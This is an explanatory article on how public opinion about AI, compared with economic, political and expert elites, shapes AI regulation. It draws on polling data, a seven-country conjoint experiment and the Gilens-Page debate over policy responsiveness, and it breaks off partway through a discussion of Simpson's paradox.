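# How Public Opinion About AI Affects Regulation and Innovation Policy, and Whether the Public or Elites Have More Influence

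## What public opinion is and how it can reach policy

Public opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) is the distribution of people's attitudes toward AI systems, the companies that build them and the rules that might govern them. Researchers usually estimate it with surveys. Legislatures pass laws on AI, regulators interpret them, governments fund research, and companies decide what to release. Any of these decisions could follow the views of most people or the wishes of investors, officials or specialists. Political scientists have argued for decades about which of these groups has more influence on other policies, such as taxes and the minimum wage, and much of their evidence comes from the United States. Those who now study AI use the same terms and have the same disputes.

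### Opinion, salience, responsiveness and congruence

An opinion is a view about what should happen. For example, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents in several countries judged hypothetical AI rules and generally put safety ahead of innovation.

Salience is how much weight people give an issue compared with others, especially when they vote. Someone may want AI companies to test their models before release and still vote entirely on the price of groceries. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), published days before the November 2026 US midterm elections, reported that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) points out that if voters change their minds on an issue but still treat it as minor, a politician may not think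 it worth antagonizing the interest groups that favor the status quo. Pollsters can ask how important an issue is to the country or to the respondent personally. Research that the paper draws on suggests that personal importance is more stable and has more influence on how people vote.

Responsiveness is how much a policy's chance of adoption rises with public support for it. For example, if AI bills with 70 percent support pass more often in state legislatures than those with 40 percent support, the legislatures are responsive, even if most of the popular bills fail.

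Congruence is whether a policy or a lawmaker's vote matches what the majority wants, whatever the cause. If most people in a state want a law restricting deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI), a senator who votes for one has cast a congruent vote, whether the senator read a poll, followed the party line or had once been the target of a deepfake. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* concludes that current AI governance often does not match public preferences. This is a judgment about congruence and does not establish whether governments would change policy if public opinion changed.

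### The responsiveness equation

Political scientists commonly write the relationship between opinion and policy as a straight line:

Policy = α + β × Preferences + error

*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) sets out the standard reading of these terms. In this reading, β measures responsiveness, or how far policy shifts, on average, with each one-unit change in public preferences. If governments ignored the public entirely, β would be zero. The constant α captures whether people get more policy than they prefer (positive α) or less (negative α). The error term holds everything else that moves policy, such as budgets, courts and party bargains.

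Suppose researchers scored the strictness of AI rules in several countries from 0 to 10, scored the strictness people want on the same scale, and found α = −2 and β = 1. A country whose citizens want a 6 would have rules that score 4, and a country whose citizens want an 8 would have rules that score 6. The rules would differ between countries exactly as much as opinion does, but in every country they would be 2 points looser than citizens want.

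That reading of α depends on β being 1. With α = 2 and β = 0.5, a public that wants a 2 gets a 3, while a public that wants a 6 gets a 5, so the same positive α goes with more regulation than the public wants in the first case and less in the second. Surveys seldom allow this kind of scoring because they mostly record whether people favor a particular proposal. Researchers then enter the share in favor as "preferences" and code policy as 1 if the proposal took effect within some period (four years in the best-known American data) and 0 if it did not. With this coding, β is still informative, but α becomes something like a baseline chance of adoption, which is a poorer guide to whether people have too much policy or too little.

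Policy can be responsive to changes in public opinion without being congruent with what the public wants. *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation* (Matsusaka, 2025) gives an example in which the minimum wage is $11 and citizens who used to want $10 now want $11. A government that follows this change dollar for dollar raises the wage to $12, a dollar more than citizens want, when leaving it at $11 would have matched their preference exactly.

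Matsusaka then checked whether this happens with real legislators. Many American states let citizens force a referendum on a law the legislature has just passed, so legislators' votes can be compared with their districts' votes on the same text. Across 4,192 votes on 33 laws in ten states, legislators were congruent with their district's majority 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin flips. But a chamber's responsiveness on a given law explained less than 1 percent of the variation in its congruence. North Dakota's senate, voting in 2015 on whether to allow corporate dairy and swine farms, had the highest responsiveness of all but a congruence of only 35.6 percent. That can happen when senators are much more likely to vote yes if their districts are more favorable to the law, but a majority of the chamber votes yes against the wishes of its districts. None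 of the 33 laws concerned AI, and laws that end in a referendum are more contentious than most. Still, a finding that governments "respond" to the public on AI would not show that the public gets what it wants.

Researchers also have to choose what to measure as policy. In *On Policy Responsiveness*, Wlezien separates the decisions governments make, the outputs they implement and the outcomes that result, and suggests that people may care most about outcomes. A statute requiring audits of AI hiring tools is a decision, the audits that inspectors carry out are an output, and any resulting improvement in the fairness of hiring is an outcome. Public opinion might shape the statute without affecting the audits.

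### Three meanings of "elite"

Arguments about whether "elites" or "the public" run policy often go wrong because the word covers different people.

Economic elites are people with high income or wealth, but studies differ on how high. Much of the American research compares ordinary earners with people at the 90th income percentile. Enns notes that a family at that percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two public school teachers might make in Bakersfield, California. Some political networks of the very rich require yearly donations larger than that family's income. Findings about the top tenth are therefore weak evidence about billionaires, including those who own AI companies.

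Political elites are people who hold or direct public power, such as legislators, ministers, party leaders, and senior officials. The line between them and business leaders is blurry. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, the political economist Culpepper (2021) counts the heads of the largest firms as political elites by definition.

Expert elites (in AI, researchers, engineers, and specialist lawyers and officials) have influence because of what they know. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, describes technology policy as a field that experts have traditionally dominated and that has not been very salient to the public. Companies also have expertise. Regulators need more detailed knowledge to oversee more complex industries, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a severe shortage of US federal staff who understand AI.

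Organized interests are a separate category, made up of companies, trade associations, unions and campaign groups that press for policies. A union of warehouse workers, for example, is an organized interest but not an economic elite. One person can belong to several categories. The chief executive of an AI company may be very rich, have easy access to government officials and be a technical expert.

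We can't say whether the public or elites have more influence without specifying which elites we mean. Suppose a law would make AI companies test their systems for dangerous abilities. Most voters like it, most AI researchers recommend it, and most investors in AI oppose it. If it passes, expert elites get the policy they wanted over the objections of economic elites, but a researcher who lumps the two groups together will find that "elites" had no effect.

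### The routes from opinion to policy

Opinion has several ways of reaching a decision:

- Lawmakers anticipate voters, and change position before an election because they expect reward or punishment.
- Elections replace lawmakers with others who hold different views.
- Citizens vote directly on a measure, such as a local ballot question.
- Regulators respond to comments and criticism when they write or enforce detailed rules.
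- Companies respond to customers, and to the threat of a law they would like to avoid.

The routes leave different kinds of evidence. If voters replace a legislator who opposed AI regulation with one who favors it, congruence rises even though neither politician changed their mind. If a company withdraws an unpopular product to head off a bill, a study that looks only at legislation will miss the public's influence.

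### Why influence is hard to prove

A match between public opinion and policy does not prove that one influenced the other. When groups agree, it is also hard to tell which of them had influence, and they often do agree. The political scientist Martin Gilens assembled survey data on 1,779 proposed US policies from 1981 to 2002. Enns reports that in these data, support among high earners correlates with support among low earners at 0.84 and with support among middle earners at 0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation. If rich and poor people both want a ban on AI voice clones that impersonate relatives to steal money, and the ban passes, its passage does not show which group influenced the legislature. One remedy is to study only the policies on which the groups disagree, but Enns argues that this can also produce false results.

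Elites also shape public opinion, so influence may run from elites to the public rather than the reverse. Heinrich's *Beyond formal politics* uses the term "epistemic business power" for firms' efforts to influence what policymakers, experts, the media and the public believe and which issues they take seriously. Suppose AI companies spend a year persuading people that strict rules would let China take the lead in AI, and the legislature then drops a strict bill. Policy would match the surveys, and the public would appear to have influenced the decision. Checking whether opinion or policy changed first is of limited help, because a campaign aimed at both voters and legislators can easily persuade the voters first.

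The remaining difficulty is that a third factor can move both opinion and policy. For example, after news that a self-driving car has killed a pedestrian, the public may grow warier of the technology and a regulator may suspend the company's permit. Policy would have changed after opinion did, but the regulator might have acted the same way even if the public had never noticed the crash.

Schiff's own work on AI runs into this problem. It compared about 4.9 million public messages about AI on Twitter with 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress between 2017 and 2019, using statistical models that test whether a rise in one series predicts a later rise in the other. Public attention predicted congressional attention. Schiff cautions that the methods give only limited support for causal claims, and that the result may be better understood as congruence between the two agendas. For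 example, a striking AI product could prompt discussion among the public one week and in Congress the next, without the public influencing Congress. The study also measures only attention, and a legislator may well take up a subject because people are discussing it and then do the opposite of what they want.

### Quiet politics and business power

One theory holds that the public is more likely to prevail over organized business when an issue gets more public attention. The chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics* summarizes this as "business power goes down as political salience goes up." In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) compared the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of its managers, in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Takeovers can bring layoffs and break up bargains between workers and management,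 but the public rarely pays attention to them. Culpepper found that political parties and legislatures were largely absent and that organized managers got to make the rules. The managers' advantage came from their lobbying capacity and legislators' willingness to defer to them, and Culpepper rules out campaign donations as the main source.

A company has a great deal to gain or lose from a law on its own industry, while each voter has little. *Law Proofing the Future* makes this point about large technology firms. Voters also have limited attention, so on most issues nobody outside the industry follows what happens. Politicians then hand the question to committees of experts, many of whom work for the companies or owe their seats to them, and the choice of committee itself biases the result. When the media cover an issue, a lawmaker who expects voters to notice can no longer defer to business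 without political risk. In the equation, β for the general public should therefore be larger on issues that people follow.

According to an article in American Affairs, Mark Smith examined well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's biggest spenders on lobbying, took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. In the European Union, according to The Loop's *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting*, citizen groups have more influence than business when the groups are in the media, and influence is more even when they are not.

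Culpepper and colleagues also tested how news coverage of a scandal affects public opinion. In 2023 they surveyed 3,986 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, randomly giving each person one of two articles to read. One described the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy obtained private data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, and the other was a neutral piece about a retailer. In all four countries, the scandal article raised support for regulating technology companies and made the issue more important to people personally. The share strongly in favor of regulation rose from 36 to 50 percent among centrists and conservatives who read it, and from 53 to 63 percent among progressives. Because the articles were assigned at random, a third factor can't explain the link between coverage and opinion. The evidence that opinion then affects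 law is historical. Taeku Lee, one of the experimenters, told Simon in *In wake of public outrage, professor sees hope for democracy* that about 200 US food-safety bills had died in Congress before the writer Upton Sinclair exposed the meat industry, and that legislation followed within months.

Business can still win when an issue gets public attention. Culpepper describes a Swiss vote on an inheritance tax in which united business associations argued that the tax would destroy small firms, the press took up the argument, and the initiative failed. Lee gives the example of petrochemical pollution around Lake Charles, Louisiana, which destroyed a historically Black town without rousing the rest of the state. Strong Danish unions also use the kind of quiet influence that business does. Culpepper is more worried that if people no longer see the same news, coverage may stop signaling to politicians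 that voters are watching. Heinrich's point about firms shaping beliefs also applies here, because the theory treats salience as a check on business, yet companies have some power over what becomes salient.

Public attention can differ between parts of AI policy. Voters may follow a debate about whether to regulate AI at all, while hardly anyone outside the industry reads the draft standard that defines an adequate safety test. Culpepper's theory implies that companies will lose influence over the public debate but do rather well when the standard is drafted.

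## What people want from AI policy and how firmly they want it

Most Americans say the government has done too little to regulate AI. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult US citizens in February and March 2026. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65 percent said the government had done "too little," 26 percent "about the right amount" and 8 percent "too much." When the center repeated the question in June and July, 68 percent said "too little," including 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

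Other pollsters find similar majorities. University of Southern California researchers polled 2,980 Americans in October for *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), and 76 percent said the government was doing too little. Daily AI users were almost as likely to say so (73 percent) as people who never use AI (76 percent). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published the same month, 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supported stricter regulation, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). Among registered voters, 57 percent said the Trump administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough, or at all, and 54 percent said the same of Congress.

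Elsewhere, people are often more hopeful about AI and trust their governments more to regulate it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries from the spring of 2025. On average, 59 percent said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, 52 percent said the products made them nervous, and 79 percent said companies should have to disclose their use of AI. About 54 percent trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 81 percent in Singapore and 31 percent in the United States, the lowest of any country surveyed. Many Americans therefore want more regulation but don't expect their government to do it well.

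None of these questions involves a trade-off, and neither do those in a September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Respondents could call every goal extremely important, but a legislature often has to choose between them.

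### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

Researchers can make people choose with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents compare invented proposals whose features vary at random. The political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg used this method for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal for regulating AI had three features:

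- **Objective:** strengthening people's safety against AI harms, or strengthening technological innovation in AI.
- **Mode:** government authorities develop the rules, or technology firms do.
- **Level:** the rules are national, or international.

Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, and chose one from each pair. Someone might have to choose between safety rules written by technology firms and innovation rules written by the government. One such choice says little about which feature mattered. But because the computer combined the features at random, safety proposals were as likely as innovation proposals to come with any given mode or level, so across 256,302 proposals the other features balance out. The researchers could then calculate a "marginal mean" for each version of each feature:

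Marginal mean = E[Y | X = l]

Here Y is 1 if the respondent chose the proposal and 0 if not. X is a feature of the proposal, such as its objective, and l is one version of that feature, such as safety. The formula gives the share of safety proposals that people chose, averaged over the other features. If nobody cared about the objective, the share would be 50 percent for both safety and innovation.

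The gap between them was 12 percentage points, so people chose about 56 percent of the safety proposals and 44 percent of the innovation proposals. These figures slightly understate the preference for safety, because in about 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same objective, and the objective could not affect the choice. If people split evenly in those pairs, they must have picked safety about 60 percent of the time when the objectives differed (0.43 × 50 + 0.57 × 60 ≈ 56). That is a clear majority, but much smaller than the shares in most polls about regulation.

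The gaps on the other two features were only about a quarter as large, with people slightly preferring government to technology firms and international rules to national ones. These averages also hide differences between countries:

| Country | Objective | Who develops the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Technology firms, slightly | International |
| China | No statistically clear preference | Government | National |
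| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

Chinese respondents leaned toward safety, but the difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.072). Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in Brazil and South Africa are more open to company rules because their states are less well equipped to govern complex technologies, and that people in the two leading AI powers are less willing to share authority with other countries. The Indian results are less certain than most because only 5 percent of the Indian sample had a low level of education, and the survey company corrected for this by counting some people's answers up to 17 times.

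People most liked safety rules made by governments and applied internationally, a combination that resembles the European Union's approach. They were least likely to choose innovation rules that firms make at the national level, which the researchers consider close to current American policy. But when respondents rated each proposal from 1 to 7, even proposals with less popular features averaged above the midpoint, so people preferred some kinds of regulation without strongly opposing the others.

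### Economic elites and AI experts

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 who had none of these. The effect of a safety objective on choices was 8.5 points smaller among the elite group, but the effect of government authority was 8.6 points larger, so better-off people did not simply want companies left alone. The two groups did not clearly differ on national or international rules.

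These people are well-off professionals, not billionaires or politicians. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, and they report it only for all seven countries combined. Some of the gap between elites and everyone else may therefore reflect differences between countries. By the survey's national brackets, 48 percent of Indian respondents and 35 percent of Chinese respondents had high incomes, compared with about 13 percent in the United States, Britain and Germany. China and India also had the weakest preference for safety, and China had the strongest preference for government authority.

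AI experts differ from the public much more, at least about what AI will do. The AI Index includes a 2024 Pew Research Center comparison in which 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts answered the same questions. The experts lived in the United States and had written or presented work for AI conferences. Seventy-three percent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23 percent of the public. For medical care the shares were 84 and 44 percent, and for the economy 69 and 21 percent. The two groups nearly agreed about elections, where 11 percent of experts and 9 percent of the public expected a positive effect.

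In more recent forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, experts and members of the public agreed only 9 percent of the time about what AI will be able to do, and where they differed, the public usually expected slower progress. For example, the typical expert thought generative AI would assist 18 percent of US working hours by 2030, while the typical member of the public thought 10 percent. The public's caution therefore doesn't seem to come from overestimating how fast AI will improve.

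People can be optimistic about AI and still want it regulated. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 83 percent of those who expected AI's impact to be very negative said the government had done too little, as did 43 percent of those who expected it to be very positive. Experts who think AI will improve medicine may still want the government to test it.

### How wording changes the answer

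A poll's margin of error covers only the chance differences in who ends up in the sample. Ipsos (2026) gives a margin of 1.5 points for a June poll of 4,531 adults, but question wording can affect a poll's results far more.

Sometimes a question's wording hardly affects the conclusion. In four 2026 polls, most Americans said AI was developing too fast, and no more than 8 percent said it was too slow. The share who said "too fast" was 63 percent in the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 57 percent in a March survey by Blue Rose Research (2026), 71 percent in a May poll that YouGov (2026) cites, and 64 percent in the September AP-NORC poll. Part of the variation probably comes from the answer options, since about 15 percent chose "not sure" in the Pew and Blue Rose surveys.

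Questions about optimism are less reliable. Blue Rose Research asked whether people were optimistic or pessimistic "about the future development of Artificial Intelligence," and 44 percent were optimistic and 41 percent pessimistic. Two months later, an Economist/YouGov poll asked about AI's effects on society, and 25 percent were optimistic and 51 percent pessimistic, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Opinion may have worsened in between, but people could also expect AI to keep improving and dislike what it will do to society.

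Wording matters most in questions about trade-offs, because the pollster has to describe what people would gain on each side. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters favored developing AI carefully to manage potential risks to the country, and 2 in 10 preferred advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. In the conjoint experiment, the split was closer to 6 in 10 for safety and 4 in 10 for innovation. But in an Ipsos and Google survey across 21 countries, reported in the AI Index, 58 percent gave priority to using AI innovation to advance fields such as science and medicine, while 41 percent preferred using regulation to protect industries that AI may affect. Americans chose innovation by 53 to 44 percent.

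The Google question contrasted medical advances with the protection of industries and did not mention safety. Countries also ranked differently than in the conjoint experiment. Germany and Britain had among the strongest preferences for safety in that experiment, but most people in both chose innovation in the Google survey. India, where the preference for safety was weak, was one of the few countries where more people chose regulation than innovation. Someone in Bangalore might well want the law to protect software jobs and still want AI to advance quickly. If so, the two surveys measured different things, even though a headline could describe either as "innovation versus regulation".

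### Who pays for the poll

Google sells AI products, so it has an interest in showing that people value innovation. Campaign groups that want stricter rules, such as the AI Policy Institute and Public Citizen, also pay for polls. A sponsor can get a useful result without tampering with the answers, by choosing the questions and deciding which results to publicize.

In June 2026, Ipsos (2026) polled 1,533 people for the Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive advocacy group. They had to say whether AI in workplaces would improve the worker experience by freeing up time from repetitive tasks, or make it worse by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on workers. Sixty-seven percent said it would make it worse, and 30 percent said it would improve it. At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people what impact AI would have on employment and jobs, and let them answer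 that it would be equally positive and negative. About 58 percent expected a negative impact, 12 percent expected a positive one, and 23 percent chose the middle answer. The two questions cover somewhat different subjects, but the Groundwork poll probably made opinion look more settled than it was because it offered no middle answer.

Sponsored polls can still be right. The campaign groups' main claim, that most Americans want more regulation, matches the university researchers' findings. A sponsor's result deserves more skepticism when it depends on one unusual question and no independent pollster has found the same. Independent pollsters don't always use neutral wording either, as the Fox News question about China shows.

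### Attention, knowledge and change over time

Many people answer surveys about AI without much thought. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, about 39 percent of respondents failed an attention check that told them to ignore the question's apparent subject and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok." Respondents also chose the first-listed proposal 55.8 percent of the time, so being listed first helped a proposal about as much as a focus on safety did. The random design keeps this from distorting the averages, and preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed the attention check. But the order effect suggests that many individuals' preferences are weak enough for a trivial detail to outweigh them.

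Few people know much about AI either. Only 23 percent of respondents correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions, which asked them to identify an application of AI, an AI company and a feared consequence of AI. The preference for safety was about as strong among these people as among other respondents, which suggests that ignorance doesn't explain it. They preferred government over company authority more strongly than others did.

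More people say they are unsure when pollsters offer that answer. In 2025 the Civic Health and Institutions Project, which surveys all 50 American states, asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough, with "not sure" as a third option. According to the AI Index, 41 percent said not far enough, 27 percent said too far, and about a third were unsure. In the Annenberg surveys, only about 1 percent gave no opinion on whether the government had done too little. One question is about the future and the other about the past, but some of Annenberg's 65 percent would probably have said "not sure" if they had been given that option.

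General feelings about AI can change quickly. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked American voters whether AI programs like ChatGPT were good or bad for the country. "Good" led by 1 point in June 2023 and by 20 points in July 2025, but its lead was back to 1 point in December 2025. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that Americans were using AI more while their views of it grew more negative.

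Views on whether there is enough regulation have been steadier, at least over a few months. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys. Among them, the share saying there is "too little" regulation rose by 3.4 points, which could be chance, while opposition to data centers in their own area rose by 12.5 points. Individuals' views changed more than the totals did. The correlation between people's two answers about AI's overall impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Some people became more hopeful and others less, and these changes largely canceled out.

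Party loyalty has not yet fixed opinions on AI as firmly as on other issues. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent in 2024, would have done better or worse than Trump on eight issues. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was smallest on AI regulation, though it was still 65 points. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither party on AI. Opinion could therefore change a good deal if the parties take opposing positions and voters follow them.

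### Which regulation?

"Regulation" can mean safety tests for new models, limits on replacing workers, or a ban on AI that chooses military targets. Someone who wants one of these may be indifferent to the others. Ortutay and Sanders report that Democrats and Republicans largely agree on human control and protecting workers, but that Republicans care more about economic growth and competing with China, while Democrats care more about the environment. A bill that relaxed environmental rules to speed up AI development could divide people who all told pollsters they wanted more AI regulation.

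People also disagree about who should regulate AI. In the spring Annenberg survey, 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15 percent wanted the states to, and 33 percent were unsure. In a Fox News poll that offered voters more options, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. The 52 percent who wanted federal leadership may not all support preemption, a federal law that would stop states from making their own AI rules, because some may also want their state to be able to add rules.

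People's answers about regulation also depend on what rules they think already exist. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analyzed a German government survey of 1,506 people from June 2023, when the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought the planned European rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough, and people who hadn't looked for information about AI were less likely to have heard of the rules. Likewise, an American who says the government has done "too little" might be objecting to a particular gap in the law or might assume there is no law.

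Lawmakers learn more from questions about a specific rule. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that a vast majority of Americans want to require AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks. That leaves open who writes the benchmarks, which models they cover and what happens to a company that fails. Most people have probably never considered these details, while companies have strong reasons to. A researcher who later asks whether the government followed public opinion on AI will also have to decide which survey question to measure it by. Congress could pass a weak benchmark law that matches the answers to the benchmark question, and most Americans could still say that it had done too little.

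## Does policy follow the public, the affluent or organized interests?

Much of the debate over this question relies on one American dataset, which ends in 2002 and does not cover AI. Gilens and Page used it in their 2014 paper, *Testing Theories of American Politics*, to argue that average citizens have little or no independent influence on federal policy, while affluent citizens and business groups have a lot. Newspapers declared the country an oligarchy. Other political scientists soon objected, and in May 2026 Enns showed that some of the most influential evidence came from a statistical artifact. The rich may still have more influence than everyone else, but this dataset is not enough to establish that.

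### Four theories and 1,779 policies

Gilens and Page compared four theories of who decides policy:

- Majoritarian electoral democracy: policy follows average citizens, because parties that want to win elections move toward the voter in the middle.
- Economic-elite domination: policy follows people with high income or wealth.
- Majoritarian pluralism: organized interests fight over policy, and between them they represent most citizens fairly well.
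- Biased pluralism: organized interests fight over policy, but companies and professional associations dominate. People with a small stake in a law have little reason to organize if they can leave the work to others.

Each theory already had supporting evidence, because researchers had usually studied one group at a time and the groups often agree. Gilens and Page therefore tested all the theories in one statistical model.

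They used Gilens's survey data on 1,779 proposed federal policies from 1981 to 2002. For each proposal, Gilens had estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles, whom this section calls the poor, the middle and the affluent. They used the middle to represent average citizens and the affluent to represent economic elites. Gilens and a team of assistants searched news reports and government records to find out whether each proposal took effect within four years.

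They also recorded the positions of 43 interest groups and industries, drawn mostly from *Fortune* magazine's lists of powerful lobbies, and combined them into a score:

Net alignment = ln(groups in favor + 1) − ln(groups opposed + 1)

A group that only somewhat favored or opposed a change counted as half a group. Because of the logarithms, each additional group on a side moves the score less. If no group opposes a change, the first supporter raises the score by 0.69 and the eleventh by 0.09.

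The table shows policy's estimated responsiveness to each group (β in the responsiveness equation), first with that group alone in the model and then with all three.

| Group | Alone | With the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Each group seems to influence policy when considered alone, but the estimated influence of average citizens nearly disappears once the model includes the other groups. If one in five affluent people favor a policy change and the other groups are neutral, its chance of adoption is about 18 percent. If four in five favor it, the chance is about 45 percent. The chance stays near 30 percent whether few or many average citizens favor the change.

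Gilens and Page then separated business groups from "mass-based" ones, such as unions, the retirees' organization AARP and the National Rifle Association. The estimated influence on policy was 0.43 for business groups and 0.24 for mass-based groups. Individual groups of each type had about the same influence, but roughly twice as many business groups took part in the average dispute. Business groups and "economic elites" were separate influences, since business positions had almost no correlation with the views of the affluent (−0.02). Affluent people tended to want less government spending on almost everything, while defense contractors, hospitals and farm groups lobbied for spending they would profit from.

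Policy changes often failed even when they had strong support. When at least 80 percent of the public favored a change, the government adopted it about 43 percent of the time. Even with strong support from both the affluent and interest groups, the rate was only 56 percent. The model explained about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes, so outcomes depended mostly on factors it left out or measured poorly.

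### How often do the affluent win?

Gilens and Page wrote that when most citizens disagree with economic elites or organized interests, "they generally lose." In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien checked this by counting how often middle-income and affluent people got their way. Majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6 percent of the policies. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 98 times (53 percent) and middle-income people 87 times (47 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

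That nearly even split overstates the middle's influence. In 107 of the 185 cases, the affluent wanted a change and the middle did not, so the middle could win just because most proposed changes fail. Of its 87 wins, 67 came that way. The government adopted 60 of the 185 policies. If it had chosen those 60 without regard to either group, the middle would have won about 98 times and the affluent about 87, the reverse of what happened. Branham and colleagues make a similar adjustment. Policies that only the affluent favored passed 37 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent of those that only the middle favored. The affluent did better, but by much less than the word "oligarchy" suggests.

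The poor had the least success. When only they had a majority in favor, a policy passed 18.6 percent of the time, slightly less often than policies that no group favored (23.8 percent). Of the policies that passed with affluent support over the middle's objections, 15 were conservative and 8 were liberal, including wider access to the abortion pill RU-486.

Gilens and Page had already distinguished between getting a preferred policy and having influence over it. Average citizens can often get what they want because affluent people happen to want it too. Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, repeats the point in reply to an earlier article by Enns. If the affluent changed their minds, average citizens would no longer get what they want. Counts of wins and losses measure congruence between policy and preferences, so they can't rule out this kind of coincidence.

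Enns argued in 2015 that coincidence goes further than Gilens supposed. Elkjær and Iversen (2020), in *The Political Representation of Economic Interests*, summarize his argument as the claim that policy ends up in about the same place whichever class has more influence. Suppose three bills have the support of 40, 55 and 70 percent of the affluent, and 52, 67 and 82 percent of the middle. Support is always 12 points higher in the middle. But a government that listened only to the middle would rank the bills the same way as one that listened only to the affluent, and if it had time to pass only one, it would choose the same bill.

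Another early critic argued that the model could not reliably separate two groups with such similar views. The critic reported that in a simulation where average citizens had substantial influence, the method estimated their influence as near zero more than 20 percent of the time. Gilens found that the simulation had discarded about 95 percent of its artificial datasets and that the rest were unrepresentative. With that error and another corrected, near-zero estimates occurred less than 1 percent of the time. Gilens's argument was stronger, but it addressed only one possible fault in the method.

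### How a sensible precaution created a false result

Before the 2014 article, Gilens had tried a simpler way to separate the groups, keeping only policies on which their preferences differed by more than 10 percentage points. For the 723 policies on which the poor and the affluent differed this much, estimated responsiveness was 0.02 to the poor and 0.46 to the affluent. Other researchers adopted the method because it seemed the obvious way to study unequal influence.

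Enns showed that it can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data weakens, vanishes or reverses when the parts are combined. An invented example with six policies makes this easier to see. Suppose the chance of adoption follows a simple rule:

Chance = 0.1 + 0.005 × (percent of the poor in favor) + 0.3 if the affluent are keener than the poor

| Policy | Poor in favor | Affluent in favor | Keener group | Chance of adoption |
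|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | Affluent | 50% |
| B | 40% | 60% | Affluent | 60% |
| C | 60% | 80% | Affluent | 70% |
| D | 40% | 20% | Poor | 30% |
| E | 60% | 40% | Poor | 40% |
| F | 80% | 60% | Poor | 50% |

From A to B to C, and from D to E to F, support rises by 20 points at each step in both groups, and the chance of adoption rises by 10 points. The slope within each set is therefore 0.005 for both the poor and the affluent.

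A line fitted through all six policies is almost flat for the poor, with a slope of about 0.0009, while the slope for the affluent is about 0.0064. A researcher who saw only these two slopes would conclude that the government listens to the affluent and ignores the poor.

The lines differ because the bonus of 0.3 applies only to policies that the affluent favor more than the poor do. Support for these policies among the poor is relatively low (20 to 60 percent), but the bonus makes adoption likely. Policies that the poor favor more have higher support among the poor (40 to 80 percent) but get no bonus. The bonus therefore cancels most of the upward slope in the line for the poor. It makes the line for the affluent steeper, because the policies that get it also have higher support among the affluent.

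Enns found the same conditions in Gilens's data. Selecting proposals by preference gap makes a group's level of support differ between the two sets, because a group can't be more than 10 points keener than another on a policy that it supports at 5 percent, or more than 10 points less keen on one that it supports at 95 percent. Proposals were also more likely to pass when the affluent were the keener group, and these proposals outnumbered those on which the affluent were less keen.

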